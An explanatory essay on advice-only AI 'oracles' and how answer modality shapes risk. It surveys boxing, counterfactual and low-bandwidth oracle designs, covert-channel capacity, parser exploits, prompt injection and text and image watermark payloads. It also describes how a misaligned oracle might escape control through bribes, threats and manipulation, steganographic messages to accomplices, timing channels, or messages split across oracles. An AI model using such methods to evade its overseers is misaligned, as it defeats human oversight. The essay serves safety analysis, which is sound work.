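# How output modality changes the risks of an advice-only AI

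## What an advice-only AI is and how its answers can do harm

An advice-only AI, which researchers usually call an oracle, can act on the world only by answering questions. It has no robot body or network connection, and it cannot send a message, move money or start a program.

That answer can be natural language, computer code, a diagram, an image or audio, and the kind of answer is called the system's output modality. The definition of an oracle isn't limited to plain text, although discussions tend to assume it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), for example, counts image labelling and speech synthesis as question answering. Modality matters because text, code and images pass through different software and affect people differently, so a restriction that helps against one danger may do nothing about another.

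A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, could steer events according to goals that its makers got wrong, and nobody has a general method for specifying the right ones. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) therefore examines an oracle, an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". An oracle seems to avoid the problem because every action would go through a human, and it could still help a doctor make a diagnosis or a politician choose a climate policy.

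### From the box to the oracle

The idea of an advice-only AI is older than the name. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "ultraintelligent machine" that would be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which already makes it an adviser of sorts. Eric Drexler, a theorist of nanotechnology, later proposed surrounding such machines with rules or physical barriers so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, discusses both men and considers confinement hopeless. If you were locked in a house with only a thin data link to captors who thought a million times more slowly than you, ten years of your planning would take about five minutes of their time. During those years you could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to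 set you free.

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, turned this dispute into a game. One player plays an AI in sealed hardware with a single text channel, and the other plays the gatekeeper. They talk for at least two hours, and the AI player wins if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets the AI out. Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games, for stakes of $10 and $20. According to the Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, he and another player, Justin Corwin, have won many of their games but not all. The players keep the conversations secret, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right.

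The game's rules are more instructive than its scores. They deliberately limit the test to persuasion. A gatekeeper who accepts a complicated blueprint from the AI, or lets it send requests to web servers, has not lost, even though a real AI could obviously use either one to escape.

Yudkowsky wrote *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) to set out the standard replies to a proposal people kept reinventing, the oracle, an AI that only answers questions. One reply addresses the hope that such a system would need no goals. Yudkowsky objects that picking the right answer out of all possible answers takes a powerful search, and the search has to aim at something. A system that aims at good answers then has reason to gather information and improve its own code. LessWrong's wiki page *Oracle AI*, which credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes the extreme case of an oracle that converts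 all the matter around it into computing hardware to answer the question better. The same page reports that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded more cautiously that oracles are probably safer than AIs that act freely.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the AI is perfectly confined except for one output channel. They write that even then "the AI can affect the world through its answers". They propose two designs in response, one that answers as if nobody will ever read the answer and one that must choose from a limited set of answers.

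For most of this history the oracle was hypothetical. Today a chat assistant comes close to being one when it has no web search, code execution or access to anyone's files, because all it can do is reply. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering language model as an agent whose actions consist of text and which has less control over its surroundings than other agents have. However, a chat assistant serves a very large public, whereas the early proposals were for an oracle with a few wary operators. Its answers also open in a browser or an app that is online, which can give an answer a route to the network that the model lacks.

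Some researchers want to build an AI that does not act. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains observations, attaches probabilities to its claims and keeps no memory between questions. They concede that its answers would still affect the world through its users' decisions. Genewein and colleagues doubt that such designs will dominate, because human oversight is slow and removing it is profitable.

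### The path of an answer

Suppose a technician at a small company asks an oracle for a diagram of how the web server, the database and the backup machine connect. Five things happen between the model and any effect on the company:

1. The model produces the answer.
2. A parser, the program that reads a file or notation, turns it into something usable.
3. A renderer displays it, for example by turning markup into a page or a picture.
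4. The technician reads it.
5. Someone acts on it, or runs it if it is code.

Hidden information enters at the first step, when the answer contains a hidden payload, meaning content that the technician does not see and that is meant for another person or program. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message so that its existence goes unnoticed. It is one kind of covert channel, which is any path that carries information although nobody designed it to. A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry, in bits, per answer or per unit of time; one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. A hidden payload has no effect unless it reaches a recipient that can find it, such as a second AI system that later receives the same file.

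An attack on software happens at the second or third step and takes one of two forms. In the first, the answer is an exploitable artifact, a file whose odd structure triggers a flaw in the parser and makes it do something its programmers never intended. The second needs no flaw, because many formats allow active content, such as links, scripts or images loaded from elsewhere, and the renderer handles it as designed. For instance, when a renderer fetches a remote image, the request can send private data out.

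Both forms matter a good deal for the oracle's main selling point. The human check is the fourth step. The software has already opened the answer before the technician reads any of it, so the technician's scepticism can't protect against anything that happened before then.

Persuasion belongs to the fourth step, where the answer changes what the reader believes or wants. This is the risk in Yudkowsky's game, but the result can be less dramatic than an escape. For example, an oracle could lead the technician to trust it more than it deserves.

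The last risk is that someone follows harmful advice. The arrow on the diagram points the wrong way, the technician rewires the backup to match, and the company loses its records. With code, the fourth step can be skipped, because many people run programs they have not read.

Accurate advice can still do harm. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives the example of a respected system that predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. The prediction makes investors lose confidence, and the company fails as predicted. Bengio and colleagues describe a worse case, in which any of several different predictions would come true if the oracle made it. An oracle that only makes accurate predictions would then, in effect, determine which outcome occurs.

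### Modality and format

An answer's format is the file type or notation that carries it, such as plain text, SVG, PDF or PNG. The same modality, such as an image, can come in several formats, and two answers that look identical on the screen can carry quite different risks because their formats differ. For attacks on software, the risk depends on who wrote the material that the parser reads. The oracle can answer the technician's request in at least three ways that differ in this respect.

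The AI can describe the network in words, for example by saying that the web server queries the database and that the database copies itself to the backup machine every night. The software displaying this answer does little more than decode characters and put them on the screen, as long as it treats the answer as plain text. But many chat windows also interpret light markup such as Markdown, in which a few characters can create a link or load an image, so a written answer can still include active content.

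An advice-only AI can write diagram markup. SVG, a common format for drawings, uses text to list shapes, positions and labels, which a browser parses and draws. The technician sees three boxes, but the model wrote every character the browser parsed, and the file can also contain scripts, links and parts that never appear in the picture.

The AI can instead produce a bitmap. The model chooses the colour of each point in a grid, and a separate, trusted program saves the grid as a PNG file. Because the trusted program writes the structure of the file, the model has no direct way to corrupt it or insert a script. But a bitmap gives the model far more room for a hidden message than text does. A bitmap of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, at 24 bits a pixel, takes up 24 million bits before compression, while a 100-word description takes up about 5,000. Only part of either could carry a hidden message without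 spoiling the answer.

A bitmap is a narrower output than markup when the risk is an attack on software, but a much wider output than words when the risk is hidden information. "Narrowing the output" is therefore ambiguous unless we know which risk is meant.

The bitmap's advantage also depends entirely on the trusted program. If the model writes the bytes of the PNG file itself, the parser again has to read the model's output directly. If the model writes a short program that draws the picture, the answer is code, even if the technician asked for an image. Similarly, a model that generates a sound wave controls the tone of voice and the background noise, whereas a model that passes words to a fixed speech synthesiser controls little more than the words.

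### Where the danger comes from

A bad answer can have three quite different origins.

The oracle literature is mostly about misaligned models, which pursue aims their makers did not intend. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that wants to escape and has at least one possible output that would eventually let it do so. They reason that a design that works in this case will work in easier ones. Genewein and colleagues note that even an oracle whose only goal is to reduce its future prediction errors has an incentive to make the world more predictable and to manipulate its users into asking questions with predictable answers. The system need not be superintelligent or even general. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) applies the word "oracle" to specialised mathematical software and warns that a larger AI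 system might exploit weaknesses in such a component to manipulate the human user.

In other cases the model has no bad aims and the danger comes from an outsider. Prompt injection is text in material an AI reads that the AI wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, the technician might paste in a supplier's manual in which somebody has planted a line for AI systems. The answer may then serve whoever planted the line. Switching off the oracle's tools limits what the outsider can achieve but does not prevent prompt injection, because the oracle still reads the material it is given.

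Sometimes the model makes a mistake that nobody intended, such as drawing an arrow that points the wrong way. Such errors mostly do harm at the last step, when someone follows the bad advice. An error might occasionally produce a broken file that crashes a viewer, but it won't produce a secret message to a confederate, because that requires intent.

Keeping the origins apart matters because defences rarely cover all three. Canonicalisation rewrites an output into one standard form, so that invisible or meaningless variation disappears. It can strip out a hidden payload regardless of who put it there, although some residual capacity, the capacity left after a defence, may remain. The arrow will still point the wrong way. A careful human reviewer has roughly the opposite profile, being good at catching the arrow and poor at catching anything that never appears on the screen. (A user who asks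 for help with a crime and gets it is a separate problem, since the oracle is then doing just what its user wants.)

### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody has run a long trial of a dangerous advice-only AI, so the evidence comes from neighbouring fields, and each kind of evidence bears on a somewhat different question.

Theory can supply guarantees, such as an upper limit on how many bits an answer carries or a proof that a system gains nothing by manipulating its reader. A guarantee applies only when its assumptions are met, and a real system may not meet them. Laboratory experiments measure how much information can be hidden in actual text, pictures and sound. They show what a sender can do when it is trying to hide information, usually with the receiver's cooperation, but they provide little evidence about whether any model in use does so unprompted.

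The best evidence on persuasion comes from randomised trials, in which researchers assign people by chance to read a text, hear a voice or watch a video. A difference in beliefs afterwards then reflects the treatment and not the kind of person who prefers video. These trials test only the persuaders available at the time, on ordinary people and over limited periods, so they cannot rule out a far more capable persuader like Vinge's prisoner.

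Vulnerability records are public catalogues of flaws in software, including the parsers and renderers that open documents, images and audio. They prove that a class of attack is possible, but they are unreliable for ranking formats, since a format may have many entries because it is badly designed or only because many people have investigated it. Incident reports show that an attack worked against a real product, but they can't be used to calculate an incident rate, because nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed or how many answers caused no trouble.

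Studies of code can estimate how often a model's programs contain security flaws, and some can test whether people who use an assistant end up with less secure software. Only the second measurement covers the whole path from answer to harm, because it includes what the user does with the answer. Machine-checked proofs are unusual because the answer comes with evidence that it is correct. The proof is written in a formal language and a computer has verified every step, so the reader need not trust the system that wrote it, but must still decide whether the statement proved is the one that mattered.

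The most direct evidence comes from tests in which researchers restrict a system's output and measure how much this reduces both its danger and its usefulness. A system can easily pass a test that reports only the reduction in danger, since an oracle that never answers is perfectly safe.

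## Theory: what limiting the answers can guarantee

An oracle in perfect isolation can still do harm through its answers, and *Thinking inside the box* (2012) concludes that this kind of AI "still remains potentially dangerous". According to Armstrong and O'Rourke, the oracle could, for example, feign goodwill, offer bribes, make threats, or give answers that slowly change the world in ways that lead to its release. One obvious control, already considered in *Thinking inside the box*, is to restrict the answers themselves, if necessary to yes or no.

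Later theoretical work covers the oracle's motives as well as its output. An oracle with no reason to misuse its answers wouldn't deceive anyone through text, code or pictures, but it could still make mistakes or repeat something an outsider had planted. If nobody can rule out a bad motive, limiting the output is the only option left.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when its answer stays unread. One round goes like this:

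1. An operator asks about something that will later have a definite value, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle writes down a prediction.
3. A random draw decides what happens to it. With a small probability the system hides the prediction from everyone, an event the designers call an erasure.
4. After an erasure, an automated program waits for the true value, compares it with the prediction and pays a reward for accuracy.
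5. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the prediction.

F is the true value, o is the oracle's prediction, and I is 1 if the prediction is erased unread and 0 otherwise. The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest average score when the forecaster reports its honest expectation. A common choice is −(F − o)². Since R is zero whenever anyone reads the prediction, the oracle does best by reporting the value it expects F to have if nobody reads it. An unread prediction can't affect F, so the oracle gains nothing by choosing one that manipulates people.

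Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on 26 fictional companies, with a small neural network as the oracle. If nobody saw the prediction, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. If the public saw it, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the predicted profit, to imitate the effect of a forecast on investors and customers. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 when the oracle publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones, because it kept predicting the profits companies would make if nobody saw the forecast.

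The design accepts that inaccuracy so that the oracle isn't rewarded for making its own forecasts come true. An ordinary oracle, rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts, could predict 10.5 for the same company. Publishing that forecast would raise the profit by three quarters, from 6 to 10.5 (70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5), and so make the forecast exactly right.

For this design to work, the automated program must be able to score the answer, so asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure and records the result. The operator also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's forecast.

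A counterfactual oracle's answers can be any length, so it could in principle answer with an essay or a diagram. But the scoring program has to open whatever the oracle produces, and Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can't manipulate that program. That assumption is fairly mild when the answer is a single number. A program that scores diagrams or code needs a parser, though, and a flaw in the parser would let an answer affect the world even if no human read it.

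### Choosing from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts the output directly. The operators write a list of permitted answers and make sure none of them could lead to the oracle's escape. The oracle picks one, people read it and act on it, and the operators then reward the oracle based on the outcome. For example, the list might name the companies on a stock exchange, and the question might be which share will do best next week. If the chosen share ranks r-th out of m, the reward can be (m − r)/(m − 1), which is 1 for the best share and 0 for the worst.

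The operators can also ask subtle questions, such as which of several research projects deserves funding. They can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better they judge its choice to be, even if that judgement is entirely subjective.

Here people always read the answer, and their reading it can make it true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. The worst questions are those where an outcome becomes likely merely because the oracle named it.

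A list of permitted answers also protects against attacks on software. A trusted program can store these answers and accept only a number from the oracle, so the oracle writes nothing a parser has to interpret. The stored answers could be sentences, diagrams or recordings.

It is hard to know whether the list is safe. Where no natural list exists, the operators could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones, but there is no established way to estimate this. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) treat the effect of message length as an empirical question in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*.

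Short answers can also be dangerous in combination, even if each comes from a list of safe answers. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They might ask two oracles for 5 bits each. This works if they can check the first half and close that episode before they ask for the second. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle can contribute half of a dangerous message, and both benefit when somebody reads the whole message.

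### Will the oracle care only about the current question?

Both designs assume an episodic reward, meaning that the oracle seeks only the reward for the current question. Readers of *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's online announcement of the work, questioned this assumption. One suggested that an oracle could answer every question with the message that secures its release, and wait for someone to read it. Armstrong replied that the episode ends before anyone reads the message, so a later release would not increase the oracle's reward. When asked whether this just assumes that the AI will "play nice", Armstrong answered that people choose the reward and can train the oracle one episode at a time.

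This reply establishes what the training rewards, but not what the trained system will pursue. Bengio and colleagues call this gap goal misgeneralisation, where a system behaves as intended throughout training and testing but has learned a different goal that shows only in use. An oracle could score perfectly in each episode and still have learned a goal that concerns what happens after the episode ends.

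Another reader raised a stranger objection, which nobody in the discussion answered. A very capable oracle might treat its own answer as evidence about what other oracles do. If it sends a dangerous message, similar systems have probably done the same, and one of them may already be free and about to release this oracle before the shutdown. Sending the message doesn't cause any of this, but it raises the oracle's estimate of its chance of being freed within the episode. The strength of the objection depends on whether a superintelligent system would reason this way, which nobody knows.

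Another proposal was to improve the counterfactual oracle by having it assume that people will ignore all its future answers too, which would make it safe to ask again. Armstrong objected that its answers would then describe a world in which n answers in a row had been erased. If one erasure has probability ε, that world has probability εⁿ, and the operator in it is probably behaving very oddly out of frustration. Making erasures rarer seemed the better option.

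A causal diagram shows more precisely what the counterfactual design achieves. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) draw the system's decision, its reward and the relevant events as points, with arrows from causes to effects. They prove that, once the arrows for information the system doesn't need are deleted, the system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from that thing to the reward.

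In an ordinary question-answering system, the answer affects the world, and the state of the world determines whether the answer was correct. The system therefore has an incentive to influence the world, even though accuracy is its only goal. The counterfactual design rewards accuracy only when nobody reads the answer, so the system still has that incentive but no means of acting on it. When people do read the answer, the reward is always zero, which removes the incentive. A low-bandwidth oracle has both the incentive and the means to influence the world, so its safety relies on every permitted answer being harmless.

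A proof of this sort is reliable only if the diagram includes every relevant arrow. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a Super Mario game that will run arbitrary code if a player makes the right sequence of moves. An answer that exploits a flaw in a viewer or scoring program would likewise have an effect for which the designers drew no arrow. The incentive analysis covers answers that people read and gives no assurance about the software that opens them.

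### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

Another approach is to try to build a predictor that never acquires goals, rather than restrain an oracle that has them. Bengio and colleagues aim to do this with their Scientist AI, which takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and a range of possible actions, and that the Scientist AI has no goals and can do very little besides state probabilities.

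For this to work, each question must have exactly one correct probability. If several answers were equally correct, a hidden agent inside the system could choose between them according to their effects. This can happen, for example, when a question is conditional on an impossible event. The probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B, so if B is impossible, the result is zero divided by zero and any number fits. The system should therefore reject such questions. Operators can also ask for the probability of an event on the assumption that somebody deletes the answer at once, much as in the counterfactual oracle. They can then use a second copy of the system to judge whether releasing the answer would do harm.

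*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the proposal into a formal argument. The predictor's training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the effects of a released prediction never feed back into training. In use, a guardrail withholds an answer if the predicted harm from releasing it, compared with staying silent, exceeds a threshold. A predictor could cause a disaster only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such predictors are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, and training does not reward finding them. Under assumptions that make this precise, the paper proves that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is small.

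The theorem covers only this kind of coordinated harm. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people's misuse of accurate answers. It is therefore least reassuring where a single wrong answer can cause the harm. The paper also specifies what the system that prepares the training data must do, but doesn't yet give an algorithm for it.

Self-fulfilling predictions also leave the oracle free to choose among answers, since more than one could come true if announced. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes that the oracle report a set of values instead of picking one. It proves that a suitable set always exists, is never empty, and reduces to the usual single number when the announcement has no effect on the outcome.

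In other cases no forecast is correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified Covid example. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast puts the probability of many cases above one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few cases, and a lower one leads to many, so every forecast is wrong. The remedy is to give two forecasts, one of many cases without distancing and one of few cases with it. Both remain correct after publication.

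Both remedies make the answer longer, because one gives a whole set instead of a single member and the other gives two conditional forecasts instead of one unconditional forecast. If the concern is an answer that steers events, the narrowest output can therefore be the worse choice.

### Advice that an opponent can also read

Even an honest oracle can't always control whom its advice helps. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender and an attacker with directly opposed interests. Both know the game but lack the computing power to find their best strategies, and both can read an oracle's advice. For almost all such games, someone who knows the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations, which is comparatively easy. So if the attacker has at least as much computing power as the defender,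 an oracle whose advice lets the defender play perfectly in every game also lets the attacker play perfectly.

This result does not depend on the length or modality of the advice. One of the paper's examples needs just one bit. A treasure lies in one of two places, each player searches one place, and they split the treasure if both find it. Without advice, each player gets half the treasure on average. If the oracle tells only the defender where to look, the defender's average rises to three quarters, but if it tells both players, the defender's average falls back to half.

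Restricting the answer can help if the restriction fits the situation. In another example, the world has four equally likely states. Two favour a defender who knows the state, and two favour an attacker who knows it. An oracle that announces the state every time gives the defender an average of one half. The average rises to three quarters if the oracle announces only the two states that favour the defender and sends the same uninformative message in the other two.

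However, silence can backfire because it also conveys information. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the oracle can publish proof of strength. The oracle will do so whenever the defender is strong, because this deters the attacker. But an attacker who knows this will read silence as a sign of weakness and launch a major attack. In Mattsson and colleagues' example, the defender's average payoff falls from 2 without the oracle to −3.5 with it, although the oracle is on the defender's side.

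The paper's main theorem assumes that everyone can interpret the advice. This excludes, for instance, a message that only the defender has the key to decode. Without this assumption, one public answer can mean different things to different readers, which a hidden payload requires.

### What a warden can detect

In 1973, long before anyone proposed an oracle, Butler Lampson described a similar problem, the confinement problem. A customer runs someone else's program on private data, say to work out a tax bill, and wants to be sure that the program doesn't pass the data to its author. Even if the customer blocks files and messages, the program can encode information in the amount it bills for its services, or in how heavily it loads the machine, which other programs may notice. The customer has to control everything that goes into such channels, including the covert ones. An oracle's answer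 resembles the bill because it is a legitimate message that the customer needs, written by a program the customer doesn't trust.

The prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons introduced in 1984, adds an inspector. Alice and Bob want to plan an escape, but the warden, Eve, reads every message they exchange and stops anything suspicious, so they have to hide the plan in messages that look innocent. For an advice-only AI, the oracle is Alice, the human reviewer is Eve, and Bob is whoever the hidden payload is meant for.

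In 1998, Christian Cachin gave a precise definition of "looks innocent". Suppose Eve knows the probability C(m) of each message m among innocent messages. Its probability among messages with hidden content is S(m). Cachin measured the gap between the two distributions by their relative entropy, the sum over all messages of C(m) × log₂(C(m)/S(m)). If the distributions are identical, the gap is zero and Eve can only guess, however clever she is. If the gap is at most ε and Eve never accuses an innocent message, she must let through at least a fraction 2^(−ε) of the messages with hidden content, or 93% for ε = 0.1.

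This standard is attainable for text from a language model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods with security proofs, four of which leave the model's choice of words statistically unchanged at every step. The sender and receiver need a shared secret key and usually the same language model, which an oracle and its accomplice would somehow have to arrange. Still, an operator can't count on inspection to find a well-hidden message, though the operator can limit its length.

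### How many bits an answer can carry

Suppose the oracle must choose one of k answers, and the recipient observes only which one it chose. If two secrets lead to the same answer, the recipient can't tell them apart, so one answer can distinguish at most k secrets. An n-bit secret has 2ⁿ possible values, so one answer can fully reveal it only if 2ⁿ ≤ k, or n ≤ log₂ k.

This ceiling holds no matter how intelligent the oracle is or what code it has agreed on with the recipient. If the oracle uses some answers more often than others, the limit falls to the entropy of its choices, which is the sum of −p × log₂ p over the probabilities p of the answers. The entropy equals log₂ k only when all k answers are equally likely.

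A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit of information, and a choice from a list of 1,000 options carries at most 9.97 bits. This limit is the same whether the options are finished diagrams or finished sentences, and it is far below what the oracle can convey in one paragraph that it writes freely.

Language models write free text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token could carry up to 16.6 bits, and a 500-token reply about 8,300. But a reply that used all this capacity would be gibberish, and any warden would stop it. To pass Cachin's test perfectly, the reply must have the same probabilities as ordinary prose, so it can't carry more bits than the entropy of ordinary prose. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that printed English has between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of entropy per letter. At roughly four characters to a token, this gives 2.4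 to 5.2 bits per token, or 1,200 to 2,600 bits for the whole reply. The true figure varies with the model and the question, and how close real senders get to it has to be measured in the laboratory.

Now suppose the oracle wants to pass on a 128-bit secret, a common length for an encryption key.

| Kind of answer | Most bits per answer | Fewest answers for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 128 |
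| Yes, no or a refusal | 1.58 | 81 |
| One of 1,000 listed answers | 9.97 | 13 |
| 500 tokens of ordinary prose | about 1,200 to 2,600 | 1 |

On Shannon's figures, the prose reply could carry the key in only 25 to 54 of its tokens, about a sentence or two. The list of 1,000 answers is much more restrictive, but it could still pass on the key over 13 questions, which someone could ask in a short afternoon. Even a yes-or-no oracle that answers 1,000 questions a day could pass on seven such keys daily if one recipient saw all the answers, so the number of answers needs a limit as well as the information in each one.

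The count must include everything the recipient can observe, including when the answer arrives. An oracle that can choose which second of a minute to reply in can send up to log₂ 60, or about 5.9, extra bits, while a yes or no carries at most one. This is similar to Lampson's example of a program that leaks information through its effect on the machine's load. The operators can close this channel by releasing every answer at a fixed time after the question.

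Short lists have another advantage besides the ceiling. An oracle limited to yes or no can send a hidden message only by sometimes giving the wrong answer, which the operators may catch when they check. In free text, it can say yes in many equally good ways. If 1,024 wordings would satisfy the reader, the oracle can tell the truth every time and still hide 10 bits in each answer. Canonicalisation counters this by replacing all the wordings with one.

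### How much one bit can decide

An oracle with a tiny output can still do serious harm, because the ceiling limits how much information an answer can covertly pass to a recipient, not how much depends on the answer. An oracle with k permitted answers can bring about the worst of the k outcomes that would follow from them. A smaller k reduces the number of possible outcomes but doesn't limit how bad they can be. In the Covid example, whether a whole population faces restrictions depends only on whether the forecast is above or below one half.

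Miller and colleagues' chess proposal illustrates the same point with lower stakes. They suggest training two kinds of chess oracle, one to help its player win and one to make the player lose, without telling the player which is giving the advice. The hostile oracle would recommend moves that look strong but turn out badly several moves later. In a position with 32 legal moves, each recommendation carries at most 5 bits, which is enough to lose a game.

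Following advice from an oracle one distrusts can be rational. Miller and colleagues imagine N doors with a prize behind one of them, and an oracle that can identify the right one. Guessing wins with probability 1/N, so the player should follow the oracle whenever the chance that it is friendly exceeds 1/N. With 1,000 doors, the player should follow even an oracle that is 99.8% likely to be hostile. Someone who desperately needs an answer and has no other source of help is in much the same position.

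Short answers also affect people who have little reason to follow them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) includes an experiment in which 201 people repeatedly chose between "one-boxing" and "two-boxing" while an AI predicted their choices. The terms come from a philosophical puzzle about whether to take one box or two when a predictor has already guessed your decision. The AI followed a fixed prediction policy that participants didn't know. Its accuracy rose over time when it consistently predicted two-boxing, because people changed their choices to match, but stayed fairly stable when it consistently predicted one-boxing.

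A prediction that never changes carries no information by the measure of the previous section, since log₂ 1 is zero, yet it still influenced people. The effect was shown only in a laboratory task with a single kind of choice, but that is enough to refute the idea that influence falls to zero when the number of bits does.

A low-bandwidth oracle protects its user if every answer on the list is tolerable, including the wrong ones. This depends more on the question than on the length of the list. The answer to "Which of these ten approved drugs should we test first?" carries at most 3.3 bits, and the worst choice wastes a trial. The answer to "Is it safe to restart the reactor?" carries at most one bit, but a wrong "yes" could cause an accident.

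## Laboratory measurements of hidden information in text, images and audio

By Shannon's figures, a 500-token reply in ordinary prose can hide at most 1,200 to 2,600 bits. Only experiments can show how close a real sender gets to that limit, and most of the useful ones come from watermarking, which hides a signal in a file so that somebody can later identify its source. The simplest watermarks show only that a mark is present, while multi-bit watermarks also carry a message, called the payload, such as a user's ID number. Companies and academics publish these methods along with their failure rates, so watermarks can be used to compare how much unnoticed information each modality can hold.

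Watermark payloads can both understate and overstate how much information an oracle could hide. A watermark has to survive copying, editing and compression, so most of its capacity goes to redundancy. A sender whose message reaches its recipient unaltered can hide much more. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that methods which assume unaltered text can hide almost as many bits as the text has entropy. But the operator's own software inserts a watermark, and the detector holds a matching secret key, which is help an oracle may not have. A watermark payload therefore shows that a modality has room for a hidden message of that size, but not that any model can use that room unaided.

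### Text

*WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) hid 32-bit messages in 200-token texts and recovered the whole message from 89.8% of them. BiMark, an earlier method, recovered it from 20.8% in the same test. In 500-token texts, *WeaveMark* recovered 64-bit messages 89.3% of the time. If a token is about three quarters of a word, these payloads are roughly 210 and 170 bits per 1,000 words. The watermark had little effect on quality. A standard score for machine-written summaries was 30.48 with it and 30.54 without it.

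A payload of 64 bits in 500 tokens is only about 2% to 5% of the ceiling, but it is enough to carry half of a 128-bit encryption key in a reply of ordinary length.

Editing a text often destroys the message hidden in it. When Park and colleagues replaced 10% of the tokens with synonyms, the share of 32-bit messages they recovered in full fell from 89.8% to 32.1%. When they replaced 30%, it fell to zero. Shorter messages survive editing better because a text of the same length can repeat each bit more often. A 16-bit message survived translation into French and back 36.6% of the time.

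Other results are less favorable to the sender. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested their own method and six older ones with 32-bit messages. Almost no message survived intact after they deleted or replaced 10% of the words. After another language model paraphrased the text, each bit was right about half the time, no better than chance. Their tests came before WeaveMark, which may explain part of the disagreement. The two groups agree on BiMark, which both tested. Park and colleagues recovered fewer than 1% of its 32-bit messages after 10% of the tokens had changed. *MirrorMark* (2026), which hides 36 bits in 400 tokens, also reports poor recovery after paraphrasing for every method it tested.

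Gloaguen and colleagues also object that most papers measure recovery only on texts known to contain a message. A decoder will extract some string of bits from any text, so in ordinary use part of the payload has to be used to show that a message exists. This is a fair criticism of watermarks, but it offers little reassurance to an oracle's overseers, because an accomplice who already knows which answers to read doesn't need that proof.

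### Images

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's system has watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames. The version available to partners stores 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel image. The researchers tested marked images against 30 common alterations, including compression, noise and colour changes, and read 99.59% of the bits correctly on average. With each alteration at its harshest setting, the figure was 98.07%.

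These percentages are for single bits, whereas the WeaveMark percentages are for whole messages. If errors struck each bit independently, 99.59% accuracy would leave a 136-bit message intact only about 57% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the worst-damaged pictures and a sender can add redundancy to correct them. Still, the image figures look slightly better next to the text figures than they should.

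*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, lists lower visual quality, more bit errors and weaker resistance to attack as the usual drawbacks of a larger payload. In tests by Gowal and colleagues, a rival system with a 256-bit payload had a bit accuracy of 89.60%, compared with 99.59% for their own system, which has a smaller payload.

Current methods hide far less information in images than is possible. In *We Can Hide More Bits*, Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) report that the best robust methods embed about 100 to 200 bits without visible change. They enlarged an existing model and reached 1,024 bits with similar quality and robustness. They also calculated that a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels could hold roughly 500,000 bits if the only requirement were that the change stay too small to see. To test whether such capacities are achievable in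 practice, they dropped the robustness requirement and hid 456,509 bits in a plain grey image.

That is over 400 times their robust payload. *High-Capacity Robust Watermarking Technology for High-Resolution Images* (2026) falls between the two, with 32,768 bits in a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which it tests against JPEG compression and noise. So the hidden capacity of a bitmap depends heavily on what happens to the file on the way to the recipient. If nothing alters it, an image could carry a short book. (456,509 bits is about 57,000 characters at one byte each, and compression would stretch that further.)

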